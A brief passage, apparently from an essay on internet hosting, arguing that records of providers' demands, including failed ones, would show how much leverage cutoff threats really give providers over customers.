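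Records of providers' demands would be the most valuable evidence, if they included the demands that failed. If most customers gave in even to major demands, providers would have much more leverage than the public cutoffs suggest. If customers gave in only when asked to remove a couple of posts, and otherwise moved to another host, the threat of a cutoff would be little more than a way to enforce the provider's rules.
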